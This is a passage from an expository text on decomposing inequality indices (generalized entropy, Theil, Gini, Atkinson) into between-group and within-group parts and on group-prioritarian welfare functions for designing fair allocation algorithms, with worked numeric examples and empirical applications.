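| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.059 | 0.426 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.251 | 0.057 | 0.308 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.056 | 0.287 | 19% |

The between-group component hardly changes from row to row. The within-group component shrinks as c rises, because indices with a high c are less sensitive to the person at 1. The between-group share therefore depends on c, so anyone who quotes the share should also give c.

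For c below 1, the index ranks distributions exactly as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − c does, so c = 0 corresponds to Nash welfare and c = −1 to ε = 2. Nash welfare maximises the sum of everyone's log welfare, which equals n times the log of the mean minus the mean log deviation. For the four people, that is 4 × (2.015 − 0.426) = 6.36, the same as their earlier score at ε = 1. An allocator that maximises Nash welfare therefore gives equal weight to reducing the between-group and within-group components.

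### Low shares in real data

A between-group share of 14% is not unusual. Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, split the mean log deviation of household consumption per head by race, ethnicity or caste in eight countries. The between-group share was 5% in rural India, 8% in the United States, 16% in Brazil and 23% in Nepal. Only South Africa's share was much higher, at 38%, and almost two-thirds of its inequality was still within racial groups. Grouping people by location gives similar results. Differences between Madagascar's 1,248 communities account for about a quarter of its inequality.

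Some economists have drawn policy conclusions from such numbers. Sudhir Anand found that gaps between ethnic groups made up only 15% of inequality in Malaysia in the 1970s, and recommended that the government concentrate on inequality within the groups. Kanbur's objections to that inference apply here too. An allocator's designer has a further reason for caution, because the share depends heavily on the number and sizes of the groups.

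### Why the choice of c matters for an objective

In the table, the two groups have equal weights only at c = 0. At c = 2, a fall of 0.01 in group A's index lowers overall inequality four times as much as the same fall in group B's. An allocator that minimises this index therefore has a stronger incentive to even out welfare inside the better-off group, which is an odd priority for a fairness objective. At c = −1, the worse-off group has twice the weight of the better-off group.

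The weights also affect what happens when a gap closes. Suppose the allocator multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.75 in group A and by 1.5 in group B. The four people now have 3, 12, 1.5 and 13.5, both groups have a mean of 7.5, and relative inequality within each group is unchanged. The mean log deviation falls by 0.059, from 0.426 to 0.367, which is exactly its between-group component. The Theil index falls by 0.028, from 0.308 to 0.280, which is about half of its between-group component of 0.057, because group B, the more unequal group, now gets more weight.

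Elbers and colleagues describe the within-group component as the inequality that would remain if differences between group means disappeared. In general, this is true only of the mean log deviation, the index they use, because it is the only member of the family whose weights don't depend on the group means. This is a strong argument for c = 0 when an objective weighs the two components separately.

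The argument against the mean log deviation is that it is infinite if anyone has a welfare level of zero, as is every member of the family with c at or below zero. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) applies these indices to classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". It gives a person a benefit of 0 for an undeserved refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for an undeserved approval. This produces many zeros, and the paper uses c = 2. In one of its examples, a classifier makes decisions about ten people in three groups. Two are wrongly refused and two are wrongly approved, so overall inequality is 0.2. The groups' average benefits are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, so inequality between groups is 0.025, an eighth of the total.

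### What Shorrocks proved

The British economist Anthony Shorrocks showed that a designer who wants an exact split has few alternatives. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, started from the requirement that an index split into a weighted sum of the groups' indices and a term for the differences between their means. The proof also needs some ordinary conditions:

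- The index depends only on the list of welfare levels, and it changes smoothly with them.
- It is zero when everyone is equal and positive otherwise.
- Merging several identical copies of a population leaves it unchanged.

Shorrocks derived every index that satisfies these requirements. If the index must also stay the same when everyone's welfare rises by the same percentage, only the generalized entropy indices and their constant multiples remain.

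*Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) drops the requirement that overall inequality be a sum, and requires only that it can be computed from the size, mean and inequality of each group. The proof also does not assume that the index is differentiable. Even so, every index that qualifies is an additively decomposable index on a different scale, just as a logarithm rescales numbers.

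Papers in computer science sometimes state the result without its main condition. Speicher and colleagues write that Shorrocks showed generalized entropy to be the only differentiable family of indices that is unaffected by population size and the scale of the benefits. The Atkinson indices are a counterexample, since they have both properties and are differentiable for positive welfare levels. The omission does not affect that paper's results, which require only that generalized entropy indices decompose. But a reader could conclude that scale invariance alone rules out the Atkinson index, and with it the welfare functions that most designers of allocators consider.

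Two of the conditions are open to dispute. Someone who cares about absolute gaps may not want scale invariance and can use the variance instead. For the four people, the variance is 32.25, of which 26 lies within the groups and 6.25 between them. The variance would quadruple if everybody's welfare doubled.

The other condition is that the arithmetic mean represents each group. Foster and Shneyerov (1999), in *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures*, replaced it with a generalised mean and obtained a larger family with two parameters. One member is the variance of logarithms, which splits exactly if the geometric mean represents each group. Groups A and B have geometric means of 8 and 3, compared with arithmetic means of 10 and 5, and the between-group share on this measure is 22%. However, the variance of logarithms violates the transfer principle, since it can rise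 when a very well-off person gives to a slightly less well-off one. Designers who want to keep the transfer principle, the arithmetic mean and scale invariance can use only generalized entropy, and they still have to choose c.

### Why the Atkinson index does not add up

According to the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the Atkinson indices are not additively decomposable, but they meet a weaker requirement called *subgroup consistency*. This means that if inequality rises in one group and does not fall in any other, while the groups' sizes and means stay the same, overall inequality must rise. Cowell and Fiorio treat this as the minimum requirement for any index used to break down inequality by group.

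In the running example, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 is 0.20 for group A, 0.40 for group B, and 0.057 for a population in which everyone has their group's mean. The average of the two group indices plus the between-group figure is 0.357, but the index for all four people is 0.347, so the within-group and between-group parts don't add up to the total.

Other weights would not solve the problem. If everyone in group A had 10, the overall index would drop by 0.077, but the same change would lower it by 0.100 if everyone in group B already had 5. The groups' sizes and means are the same in both cases, so no weight based on them can give both answers. At ε = 1, the parts multiply instead. One minus the overall index equals the geometric mean of 0.80 and 0.60, multiplied by 0.943, which is one minus the between-group figure. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum that makes up the mean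 log deviation.

An allocator that only minimises overall inequality will therefore choose the same allocation with either index. A designer who wants to weight the components differently needs the additive form.

### The Gini coefficient and its overlap term

The Gini coefficient adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of people and divides by n²μ. The six differences among the four people add up to 50, and n²μ is 120, so the Gini is 0.417.

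The Gini coefficient does not always divide fully into inequality within groups and inequality between them. For example, if two people in one group receive 1 and 9 units of a resource and two in another receive 4 and 16, the coefficient is 0.417. This is the sum of the differences between every pair of people, divided by the number of people squared times the mean (16 × 7.5 = 120). The pairs inside each group differ by 8 and 12, so the within-group part is 20/120 = 0.167. If everyone received their group's mean, each of the four pairs that cross the groups would differ by 5, so the between-group part is also 20/120 = 0.167. The remaining 0.083 belongs to neither part.

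The missing amount comes from the person at 4 in group A and the person at 9 in group B, a pair in which the member of group A is worse off by 5. In the other three pairs that cross the groups, the member of group A is better off, by 3, 15 and 7. When one compares group means, the 5 is subtracted, so the total is 3 + 15 + 7 − 5 = 20. The Gini adds absolute differences, so its total is 30. The difference of 10, divided by 120, is the *overlap term*. It is zero only if nobody in the poorer group is better off than anybody in the richer one.

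*Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) traces the residual term in the Gini's decomposition by group to Graham Pyatt's work in 1976. Economists have since disagreed about whether the term means anything. Dilip Mookherjee and Shorrocks thought in 1982 that it was hard to interpret economically, while Peter Lambert and André Decoster later argued that it reflects the Gini's sensitivity to how far the groups' incomes overlap. Their paper *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More* proves that, for two groups, the term grows as the poorer group's incomes are scaled up and peaks when the two groups' means are equal.

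An allocator can run into this effect. If it doubles the welfare of both people in group B, to 2 and 18, the gap between the group means disappears and the between-group part of the Gini falls from 0.167 to zero. But the overlap term rises from 0.083 to 0.200, and the total Gini falls only from 0.417 to 0.375.

The Gini also fails subgroup consistency. Suppose one group has three people at 4, 5 and 15, and a second group has one person at 11. If the first group changes to 1, 10 and 13, its mean stays at 8 and its Gini rises from 0.306 to 0.333. But the Gini for all four people falls from 0.279 to 0.264, because the person at 10 is now close to the person at 11 in the other group. An allocator that minimises the overall Gini would make this change even though it makes the first group more unequal and leaves the gap between the groups the same.

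The between-group part can still be used by itself. *Inequality decomposition analysis, the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient* points out that the standard method measures this part cleanly, since the result responds only to the relative difference between the groups' averages. The difficulty is deciding what to do with the rest of the decomposition.

A common way to make the between-group and within-group parts add up to the total is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. Methods based on it remove the two kinds of gap in both possible orders and average the effects. If someone first closes the gap between groups A and B by scaling, as before, the Gini falls by 0.042. If they close it last, after giving everyone their group's mean, it falls by 0.167. The Shapley method reports the average, 0.104, as the between-group part. The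 parts then add up exactly, but neither change an allocator could make would lower the Gini by 0.104. With the mean log deviation, the drop is 0.059 in either order.

In *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, Heikkuri and Schief (2026) state axioms for how the within-group and between-group terms should behave, and prove that only one way of splitting the Gini satisfies them. The two terms add up exactly to the Gini, with no overlap term. They also show that the same framework yields the standard split of the generalized entropy indices.

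Komarova works out their formula for three people, two of whom form a group. The within-group term counts the difference between those two, and the between-group term counts the difference between each of them and the third person. For example, take the two members of group B and only the person at 4 from group A. The difference within group B is 8, the differences between the groups are 3 and 5, and n²μ is 42, so both terms are 8/42 = 0.190. The standard method gives the same within-group term, a between-group term of 0.048 and an overlap term of 0.143, so in this example the new method moves the whole overlap into the between-group term.

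This changes what the between-group term measures. If the third person had 5, the two group means would be equal, but Heikkuri and Schief's between-group term would still be 8/45 = 0.178. Their axioms require the term to be zero when the groups have the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than having the same mean. This may suit a designer who wants members of both groups to face the same spread of outcomes, but for a designer who wants equal averages, the term would still be positive after the allocator had equalized them.

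### What goes wrong with the wrong weights

A researcher can also compute the between-group part by subtracting the within-group component from total inequality, but this works only if the weights match the index. Komarova studied what happens when they don't match, using the smallest population that can have both kinds of gap: three people, split into a group of two and a group of one. She tested the mean log deviation, the Theil index, the Gini and the coefficient of variation, each weighted by population shares and by income shares.

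In one of her examples, the pair earn $0 and $46,500, and the third person earns $43,500, which is 1.87 times the pair's average. The Theil index is 0.406 for all three people and 0.693 within the pair. The correct weight for the pair's index is the pair's share of income, 0.517, which leaves a between-group component of 0.048. Weighting instead by the pair's share of the population, two-thirds, gives a within-group component of 0.462, which is more than total inequality and leaves a between-group component of −0.056.

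Komarova concludes that a negative remainder makes the decomposition uninterpretable. The remainder is useless as a measure of the gap between groups, but with population weights it does measure how much overall inequality would fall if incomes were scaled to give both groups the same average. In this example, scaling incomes until both groups average $30,000 leaves the three people with $0, $60,000 and $30,000. The remainder is negative because this raises the Theil index from 0.406 to 0.462.

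An optimiser that minimised this remainder could widen the gap between groups. Suppose one group is a pair of people with incomes of $0 and $60,000, and the other is a single person with $30,000. The groups have equal means and the remainder is zero. The optimiser would move $13,500 from the richest person to the third person, because this lowers the remainder to −0.056, even though it opens a large gap between the groups. Penalising the remainder's absolute value instead would not be enough, because the remainder is also zero when the pair earn $0 and $30,000 and the third person earns $60,000, which is four times the pair's average.

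The coefficient of variation with population weights and the mean log deviation with income weights can also give a negative remainder. The Gini's remainder is never negative, but with population weights it is zero when the pair earn $0 and $45,000 and the third person earns $45,000, even though that is twice the pair's average. It can also be positive when the group means are equal. If Komarova instead subtracted the between-group component first, the remainder would never be negative and would always grow as the pair's incomes moved apart. The between-group component should therefore be computed directly from the group means, never as a remainder.

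### Finer groups raise the between-group component

Speicher and colleagues prove that combining one set of categories with another can never lower the between-group component of a decomposable index. This is because dividing a group into subgroups moves the inequality between the subgroups' means from the within-group component to the between-group component, and that amount cannot be negative.

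If the designer treats the two people in group B as separate groups, the between-group component of the mean log deviation rises from 0.059 to 0.314, or from 14% to 74% of the total. Combining categories can raise it even more. In the earlier division by sex, the women had 4 and 9 and the men 16 and 1, so the between-group component was only 0.009. Combining the two divisions puts each person in a separate group, and the component rises to 0.426, which is all of the inequality. The gaps in each division can therefore be small even when the gaps among the combined groups are very large.

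Elbers and colleagues note that total inequality equals the between-group component that would result if every household were its own group. The usual share, which divides the between-group component by total inequality, therefore compares a handful of groups with a benchmark of perhaps millions. They propose dividing instead by the largest between-group component attainable with the same incomes, group sizes and ranking of the groups. They find this maximum by assigning the lowest incomes to the group with the lowest mean, the next lowest to the next group, and so on.

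For the four people, this means giving 1 and 4 to group B and 9 and 16 to group A, the swap that raised the moral objection to anonymity. The between-group component would then be 0.294, and the actual figure of 0.059 is 20% of that.

| | Groups | Share of total inequality | Share of attainable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B | 2 | 14% | 20% |
| India (rural) | 3 | 5% | 10% |
| United States | 5 | 8% | 15% |
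| Brazil | 4 | 16% | 20% |
| Panama | 10 | 17% | 36% |
| Nepal | 10 | 23% | 24% |
| South Africa | 3 | 38% | 55% |

Brazil and Panama look similar by the usual measure but very different by the new one. Elbers and colleagues also imagine a country of serfs and landlords in which everyone in a class has the same income. If luck makes some serfs a little richer than others, but every serf remains poorer than every landlord, the usual measure falls. The new measure stays at 100%, which fits the intuition that opportunities have not changed.

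Both percentages are better suited to reports than to objectives, because an optimiser can lower them without helping anyone in the poorer group. If the two people in group A move from 4 and 16 to 2 and 18, the group means do not change. But the usual share falls from 14% to 10%, and the share of the attainable maximum falls from 20% to 12%, because greater inequality inside group A makes both denominators larger. The between-group component stays at 0.059, so minimising it alone would not reward this change, though doing so has other dangers.

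### Equal gaps can score differently

Many fairness checks in machine learning subtract one group's rate from another's. Generalized entropy indices are calculated differently, so their between-group component can vary even when that difference stays the same. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, 70% of the people who should get a negative decision are in one group and 30% are in another. One classifier wrongly gives a positive decision to 80% of these people in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, and a second classifier reverses these rates. The difference is 20 percentage points for both classifiers, but the between-group component at c = 2 is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

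Speicher and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the groups. They count a correct decision as the benefit, so the first classifier gives the groups average benefits of 0.2 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.2. The variance between the groups is the same in both cases, 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084. At c = 2 the index is half the variance divided by the square of the mean. The mean benefit is 0.26 under the first classifier, where the larger group does badly, and 0.34 under the second. The same gap between groups therefore produces a higher index when the mean benefit is lower.

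That may be what a designer wants, but it makes the result depend on what counts as a benefit. If the positive decision is a loan or a release from jail, the person may well prefer the error. Counting the error as the benefit gives average benefits of 0.8 and 0.6 under the first classifier and reverses the ranking, with a between-group component of 0.008 for the first classifier and 0.010 for the second. A designer who wants equal absolute gaps to score equally can use the variance, which is 0.0084 in all these cases.

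Group size also determines how much a gap adds to the index. If group B still has half the mean of group A but makes up only 10% of the population, the between-group component of the mean log deviation falls from 0.059 to 0.018. At 1% of the population, it falls to 0.002. A designer who tolerates any component below 0.01 would therefore ignore a very small minority with half the welfare of everyone else. An optimiser that weighs the component against the resources needed to reduce it is less likely to do so, because helping a small group also takes fewer resources. The component divided by group B's share of the population is 0.12 when the groups are the same size and 0.19 when group B is 1% of the population.

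## How can one objective give extra weight to gaps between groups?

The most direct method is to split inequality into between-group and within-group components and weight them differently. Suppose an allocator maximises the log of mean welfare, minus three times the between-group component of the mean log deviation, minus the within-group component. If both weights were 1, this would be equivalent to maximising Nash welfare. With a between-group weight of 3, the score falls from 1.471 to 1.470 when the person at 16 in group A gains a unit and nobody loses anything, because the gap between the group means widens. The allocator would therefore leave a spare unit unused rather than give it to that person.

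*Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others* (Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine, 2024) proposes a *between-group prioritarian function*, whose score rises whenever anyone gains. The function has one aversion parameter, β, for gaps between groups and another, ω, for gaps within them, and β must be at least as large as ω.

### Scoring each group, then combining the scores

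The calculation starts with a score for each group. The score f_j of group j is the equally distributed equivalent of its members' welfare levels at aversion ω. If x_jk is the welfare of person k in group j, and each group has m members, then

$$f_j = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_{jk}^{1-\omega}\right)^{1/(1-\omega)}$$

The same kind of average, now with aversion β, combines the scores of the n groups:

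$$W_{\beta,\omega} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j^{1-\beta}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

With ω = 1, a group's score is the geometric mean of its members' welfare, which is √64 = 8 for group A and √9 = 3 for group B. Inequality inside each group lowers its score below its mean welfare, by 20% for A (from 10) and 40% for B (from 5). With β = 2, the overall score is the harmonic mean of 8 and 3, or 4.36. As with the Atkinson index, dividing this score by the overall mean of 7.5 and subtracting the result from one gives an inequality index of 0.42.

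When β = ω, the exponents cancel and the formula becomes the equally distributed equivalent of the whole population, so group membership has no effect. At β = ω = 1, the score is √(8 × 3) = 4.90, the same as Nash welfare. When ω = 0, each group's score is its mean, and only gaps between the means lower the overall score. If β = 1 as well, the overall score is √(10 × 5) = 7.07. When both parameters are zero, the score is average welfare.

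For any ω above 0, the function compares group scores, which can rank the groups differently from their means. If one group has people at 1 and 19 and another has two people at 5, the first group has twice the mean. But at ω = 1 its score is only 4.36, compared with 5 for the second group, so the function ranks it as worse off. A designer who only wants to close the gap in averages would have to set ω to 0.

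### The axiom behind the function

Fleurbaey and colleagues derive the function from a requirement about *regressive* transfers, which move welfare from a poorer person to a richer one. The requirement applies when one of two groups is better off at every rank, as group A is here (4 against 1, and 16 against 9). Suppose the person at 16 gains half a unit. If it comes from the person at 4 in the same group, the transfer must not count as an improvement. If it comes from the person at 1, who has the same rank in group B as the person at 4 has in group A, the result must be strictly worse. With ω = 1 and β = 2, the score falls from 4.36 to 4.30 in the first case and to 3.36 in the second.

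This axiom requires only that β be at least as large as ω. The person who loses in group B is poorer than the person who loses in group A, so an ordinary prioritarian would also consider that transfer worse. The axiom does not settle whether the person at 4 or the person at 9 should come first. Setting β above ω is a further moral judgement that has to rest on the arguments for group priority.

The other requirements are more familiar. The score must rise when anyone gains, and it must equal e when everyone has e. Whether a change inside one group is an improvement must not depend on the other groups. Swapping the names of two groups, or of two people in the same group, must not change the score. Together with the axiom, these requirements lead to a broad family of functions that score each group and then combine the scores. If both steps must use sums, only the version with β and ω remains.

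In proving the general theorem, Fleurbaey and colleagues wrongly assume that taking a little welfare from a person lowers the group's score by less when the group's members are better off. If the score is the geometric mean of two members' welfare, a small loss to a person at 1 lowers it by half that loss when the other member is at 1, but by one and a half times the loss when the other member is at 9. The two-parameter function does not need this assumption, because the weights derived below are always higher for a poorer person in a lower-scoring group.

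The function satisfies anonymity within groups but not across them. If the person at 4 and the person at 9 swap welfare levels, group A scores 12 and group B scores 2, and the overall score at β = 2 falls from 4.36 to 3.43. The extra weight goes to members of whichever group has the lower score, so it would shift to group A if group B's score overtook group A's.

### The weight on one more unit

An optimiser with a little more welfare to give needs to know how much the score rises for each possible recipient. The answer comes from differentiating the two steps in turn. A small gain to person k raises the score of group j by

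$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_{jk}} = \frac{1}{m}\, f_j^{\omega}\, x_{jk}^{-\omega}$$

and a small rise in the group's score raises the overall score by

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial f_j} = \frac{1}{n}\, W^{\beta} f_j^{-\beta}$$

The product of the two is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_{jk}} = \frac{W^{\beta}}{nm}\; f_j^{\omega-\beta}\, x_{jk}^{-\omega}$$

The fraction in front is the same for everybody, so only f_j^(ω−β) × x_jk^(−ω) affects the choice of recipient. The factor x_jk^(−ω) is individual priority with aversion ω. The factor f_j^(ω−β) is group priority, and its strength depends on the difference between β and ω. Both factors are positive, so no gain can lower the score.

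The table gives each person's weight relative to that of the person at 16:

| ω | β | Overall score | 16 in A | 4 in A | 9 in B | 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 7.07 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.00 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.90 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.36 | 1 | 4 | 4.7 | 42.7 |

If only the person at 4 or the person at 9 can receive the extra welfare, the person at 9 has the larger weight when

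$$\left(\frac{f_A}{f_B}\right)^{\beta-\omega} > \left(\frac{9}{4}\right)^{\omega}$$

With ω = 1 the group scores are 8 and 3, so the condition is (8/3)^(β−1) > 2.25, and the choice switches to the person at 9 once β exceeds about 1.83. That threshold applies to very small gains. For a gain of one whole unit it is about 1.74, because the weight of the person at 4 falls faster as that person gains. The threshold for small gains is exactly 1 with ω = 0.5 and 3.28 with ω = 2. The stronger the aversion to inequality within groups, the further β must exceed ω before group membership determines who is chosen.

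Under the same condition, a member of group B comes before a member of group A as long as the B member is less than (f_A/f_B)^((β−ω)/ω) times as well off as the A member. With ω = 1 and β = 2, this limit is 8/3, or about 2.7. The inequality-averse opportunity egalitarian described by Brunori and colleagues puts every member of the poorer group first, without any such limit. The function also has no limit when ω = 0, but for any larger ω, a desperate person in the better-off group can still come before a comfortable one in the worse-off group.

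Some choices don't depend on β. With two groups and ω fixed, an allocation is best at every β from ω upwards if it has both the highest score for the worse-off group and the highest sum of the two scores. At ω = 1, giving a unit to the person at 1 meets both conditions, with group scores of 8 and 4.24. A designer needs to set β only for choices like the one between the people at 4 and 9.

### Yes-or-no benefits

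Many allocators, including SAHELI, measure welfare as 1 or 0, so a single aversion parameter of 1 or more does not work for them. The two-parameter function can avoid this problem if ω is below 1. A group's score is then above zero as long as at least one of its members benefits, so β can be as high as the designer likes.

The parameters then take on a different meaning. If a share p_j of group j benefits, the group's score is p_j^(1/(1−ω)). With this score in the second step, the allocator chooses the same allocation as one that applies a single aversion parameter of (β−ω)/(1−ω) to the groups' shares. With ω = 0.5 and β = 1, this parameter is 1, so the allocator maximises the product of the shares, which is Nash welfare with groups in place of people. With β = ω, it is 0, and for groups of equal size the allocator maximises the number of people who benefit. The function cannot give priority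 to anyone within a group, because each person is recorded only as a 1 or a 0. A designer who wants to help the poorest mothers in each group first would need a welfare level that records how poor they are.

### Taking from a poorer person to give to a richer one

Once the person at 9 has a larger weight than the person at 4, the score also rises when a small amount moves from the person at 4 to the person at 9. This violates the ordinary transfer principle. With ω = 1 and β = 2, moving 0.3 units raises the score from 4.364 to 4.368, and an optimiser that could make transfers only between these two people would stop there. With β = 3, it would move 1.4 units, leaving them with 2.6 and 10.4. As β grows without limit, the transfer approaches 3.2 units, which would leave the person who started at 4 with less than 0.8, the lowest welfare of all four people.

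One argument for accepting such transfers is that giving priority to groups makes some of them unavoidable. Brunori and colleagues found the same conflict between the transfer principle and equality of opportunity. In *Social Groups and Economic Poverty*, Subramanian (2021) similarly concludes that, for poverty indices, anonymity and the transfer principle look uncontroversial in a homogeneous population but become problematic once it contains distinct social groups. A working paper of the same title proposes in response a flexible index that trades off equality between people against equality between groups, much as β and ω do.

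If ω is above 0, an optimiser also makes the transfers only when better ones are unavailable. If it could move welfare between any two people, it would start by taking from the person at 16 and giving to the person at 1, whose weight is more than 40 times as large at β = 2. For any ω above 0 and any β, it would end with everyone at 7.5. But allocators rarely have this freedom. A housing authority can't take a flat from a rich household to give to a poor one, and must choose among the people in its queue.

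The objection is that the person at 4 has little to do with the reason for the transfer. Group A scores 8 only because its other member has 16, which may not benefit the person at 4 at all. Suppose ω = 1 and β = 1.5. A small gain then goes to the person at 4. If the person at 16 rises to 64, group A's score doubles to 16, and the gain goes to the person at 9 instead. The people at 4 and 9 are as well off as before, but their priority has reversed because somebody else became richer. An ordinary prioritarian function can't produce this result, because it satisfies separability.

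This objection is weaker if members of group A share resources, as in Kanbur's example of community support, or if the person at 4 had advantages that the person at 9 lacked. It is much stronger if the good is urgent medical treatment and group membership is a poor guide to either person's history. Then β should not be far above ω. A designer can use the limit on relative welfare to check this before running the allocator. If it seems wrong for a patient to come before someone else when the patient is 2.7 times as well off, then ω = 1 and β = 2 are the wrong values for groups that score 8 and 3.

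### Group size

Fleurbaey and colleagues assume that all groups have the same number of members. For groups of unequal size, one of their suggestions is to replace each group's distribution with one of a standard size that has the same average and the same shape. Every group then counts equally in the second step, however many people belong to it. If group j has m_j members, each person's weight becomes

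$$\frac{1}{m_j}\, f_j^{\omega-\beta}\, x_{jk}^{-\omega}$$

The factor 1/m_j gives extra weight to people in small groups. Suppose group A has nine people at 4 and nine at 16, while group B still has one person at 1 and one at 9. The group scores are unchanged. But at β = ω = 1, where no group should have priority, the person at 9 has four times the weight of someone at 4 in group A. If instead group A has one person at 4 and one at 16, while group B has nine people at 1 and nine at 9, the person at 4 has 2.25 times the weight of someone at 1 in group B. Equal weight per group therefore helps small groups whether they are poor or rich. A planning algorithm that averages over groups can have the same bias.

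Weighting each group by its share of the population removes it:

$$W_{\beta,\omega} = \left(\sum_{j} \frac{m_j}{N}\, f_j^{1-\beta}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

Here N is the total number of people. A larger group now counts for more in proportion to its size, but each member has a proportionally smaller effect on the group's score. These effects cancel, so the weight is again f_j^(ω−β) × x_jk^(−ω). *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents* (Berger and Emmerling, 2017) uses population shares in this way to combine the welfare of countries. As before, β = ω ignores groups and β = ω = 0 gives average welfare. An allocator should normally use this version. Equal weight per group makes sense only if the designer thinks that a group has a claim as a group, regardless of its size.

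### Incomes in the United States

Fleurbaey and colleagues divided the United States population into six ethnic groups and applied the function to household incomes from 1970 to 2014, adjusted for household size and inflation. The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of more than 18,000 people. Average income in the sample rose from about $29,400 to $40,800, and Black Americans had the lowest average of the main groups throughout. Inequality also rose within every group they reported, so the choice of ω matters more for recent years than for earlier ones.

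One comparison covers four measures: average income and three functions with β = 1. The function with ω = 0 counts only gaps between groups, the one with ω = 1 ignores groups, and the one with ω = 0.5 is intermediate. All four measures follow similar paths, but they do not always rise and fall together. From 2000 to 2002, average income and the function with ω = 0 both rose, while the intermediate function fell. From 1990 to 1992, the function that ignores groups fell and the intermediate one did not.

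These comparisons would mean little if each ethnic group had counted equally, because only 0.3% of the 2014 sample was Hispanic, about two dozen people, compared with nearly 4,600 white respondents. Fleurbaey and colleagues do not state their weights for this calculation, but they describe the score at β = ω = 0 as average income. With groups of such different sizes, that is true only if each group is weighted by its share of the population.

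With stronger aversion, the measures diverge more. Welfare declined over the whole period at β = ω = 2, but was much flatter at β = 2 and ω = 1. Part of the decline may come from a few implausible survey answers, because an aversion of 2 makes the result very sensitive to tiny incomes. The lowest income in the 2012 sample was about $2. At ω = 2, a person with that income adds as much to the formula's sum of reciprocals as about 16,000 people with the median income, and the sample had only 8,164 people. An allocator that uses administrative data would have the same problem, and would direct resources to people whose incomes were wrongly recorded as tiny.

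### Unequal opportunities in Europe

A second application compares Germany, France, Italy and Spain in 2005, 2011 and 2019. The groups are types, as in the theory of equality of opportunity. Fleurbaey and colleagues defined them by sex, place of birth, and both parents' education and occupation, and used a regression tree to choose which combinations to separate. With β = 1 and ω = 0, inequality between types was rarely more than 20% of overall inequality. With ω = 0.5, the index was more than 50% of overall inequality in every country.

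This figure follows almost entirely from the choice of ω, although they present it as a sign that their approach counts far more of the existing inequality as unfair than the usual one does. When inequality is moderate, the index is approximately a weighted sum in which gaps between groups count in proportion to β and gaps within them in proportion to ω. At β = 1 and ω = 0.5, within-group inequality therefore counts about half as much as it does in the overall index. If 20% of inequality is between groups, the index should be about 60% of overall inequality (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). For the four people in groups A and B, the between-group share is 16% on this measure, so the approximation predicts 58%, which matches the actual ratio of 0.20/0.347.

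The rankings of countries are more informative. In 2005 Spain had the most inequality overall but the least between types, so it ranks as the most equal or the most unequal of the four countries depending on ω. In 2011, countries with more inequality overall also tended to have more between types, and at β = 1 the ranking hardly depends on ω. At higher values of β, however, France overtakes Germany once ω exceeds 1.5.

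France and Italy swap ranks in 2019 as ω varies, but that result may depend on one respondent. One of the 10,114 people in the French sample has an income of just over $6 million, about 200 times the average. If every respondent counts equally, removing that income would lower France's overall index by about 0.017. The four countries' values all lie between roughly 0.12 and 0.18, so a change of that size could alter their order.

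### Greater aversion within groups than between them

Some people want the opposite priority. If the groups are countries, they may think that inequality within a country is worse than inequality between countries, because solidarity is stronger among compatriots. Making ω larger than β may not capture this preference. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations*, found that it is difficult for any social welfare function to represent it, except in a limited way when countries start from a particular kind of similarity. In some relevant cases, the function must have greater aversion to inequality between countries than within them.

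Suppose two identical countries each have people at 4 and 16, and one unit can move from a person at 16 to a person at 4, either in the same country or in the other one. Under the nested function with ω = 1 and β = 0, the score is 8.330 if the unit stays in the country and 8.345 if it crosses the border. With β = 2, the scores are 8.317 and 8.302, so the domestic transfer ranks higher. The transfer abroad opens a gap between two countries that were equal, and ranking it below the domestic transfer requires more aversion to gaps between countries (β) than to gaps within them (ω) here.

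If the countries differ, no pair of values works for both. Suppose one country has people at 4 and 16, and the other has people at 4 and 9. At ω = 1 their scores are 8 and 6. When β is below 1, the person at 4 has more weight in the richer country than in the poorer one. A unit taken from the person at 16 should then go to their compatriot, as desired, but a unit taken from the person at 9 should also go to the richer country. When β is above 1, both units should go to the poorer country. The weight depends on where the recipient lives but not on who gives, whereas a preference for helping compatriots depends on both. Fleurbaey and Zuber point to a different kind of function, which evaluates people in pairs and then combines the results.

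Setting ω above β makes gaps within groups more important, but it also favours the person in the better-off group when two people are equally badly off. A housing authority that chose ω = 1 and β = 0.5 for racial groups would give extra weight to poor members of the richer group, which is probably not what it intended.

### The order of the steps

Berger and Emmerling built their nested function to combine inequality between people or countries with risk and differences over time. Each dimension has its own aversion parameter, and they mention separate parameters for inequality within and between countries as a possible extension. They show that when the parameters differ, the order of combining the dimensions generally changes the result. With power functions like those above, combining the dimension with the lower aversion first gives a higher score, unless the welfare levels follow a special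 pattern, such as one country always having the same multiple of another's welfare.

The same is true of groups A and B if we compare people by rank, as Roemer does. With ω = 1 and β = 2, scoring each group first and then combining the scores gives 4.36. Combining people of the same rank first (those at 4 and 1, and those at 16 and 9) with aversion 2, and then combining the two results with aversion 1, gives 4.29.

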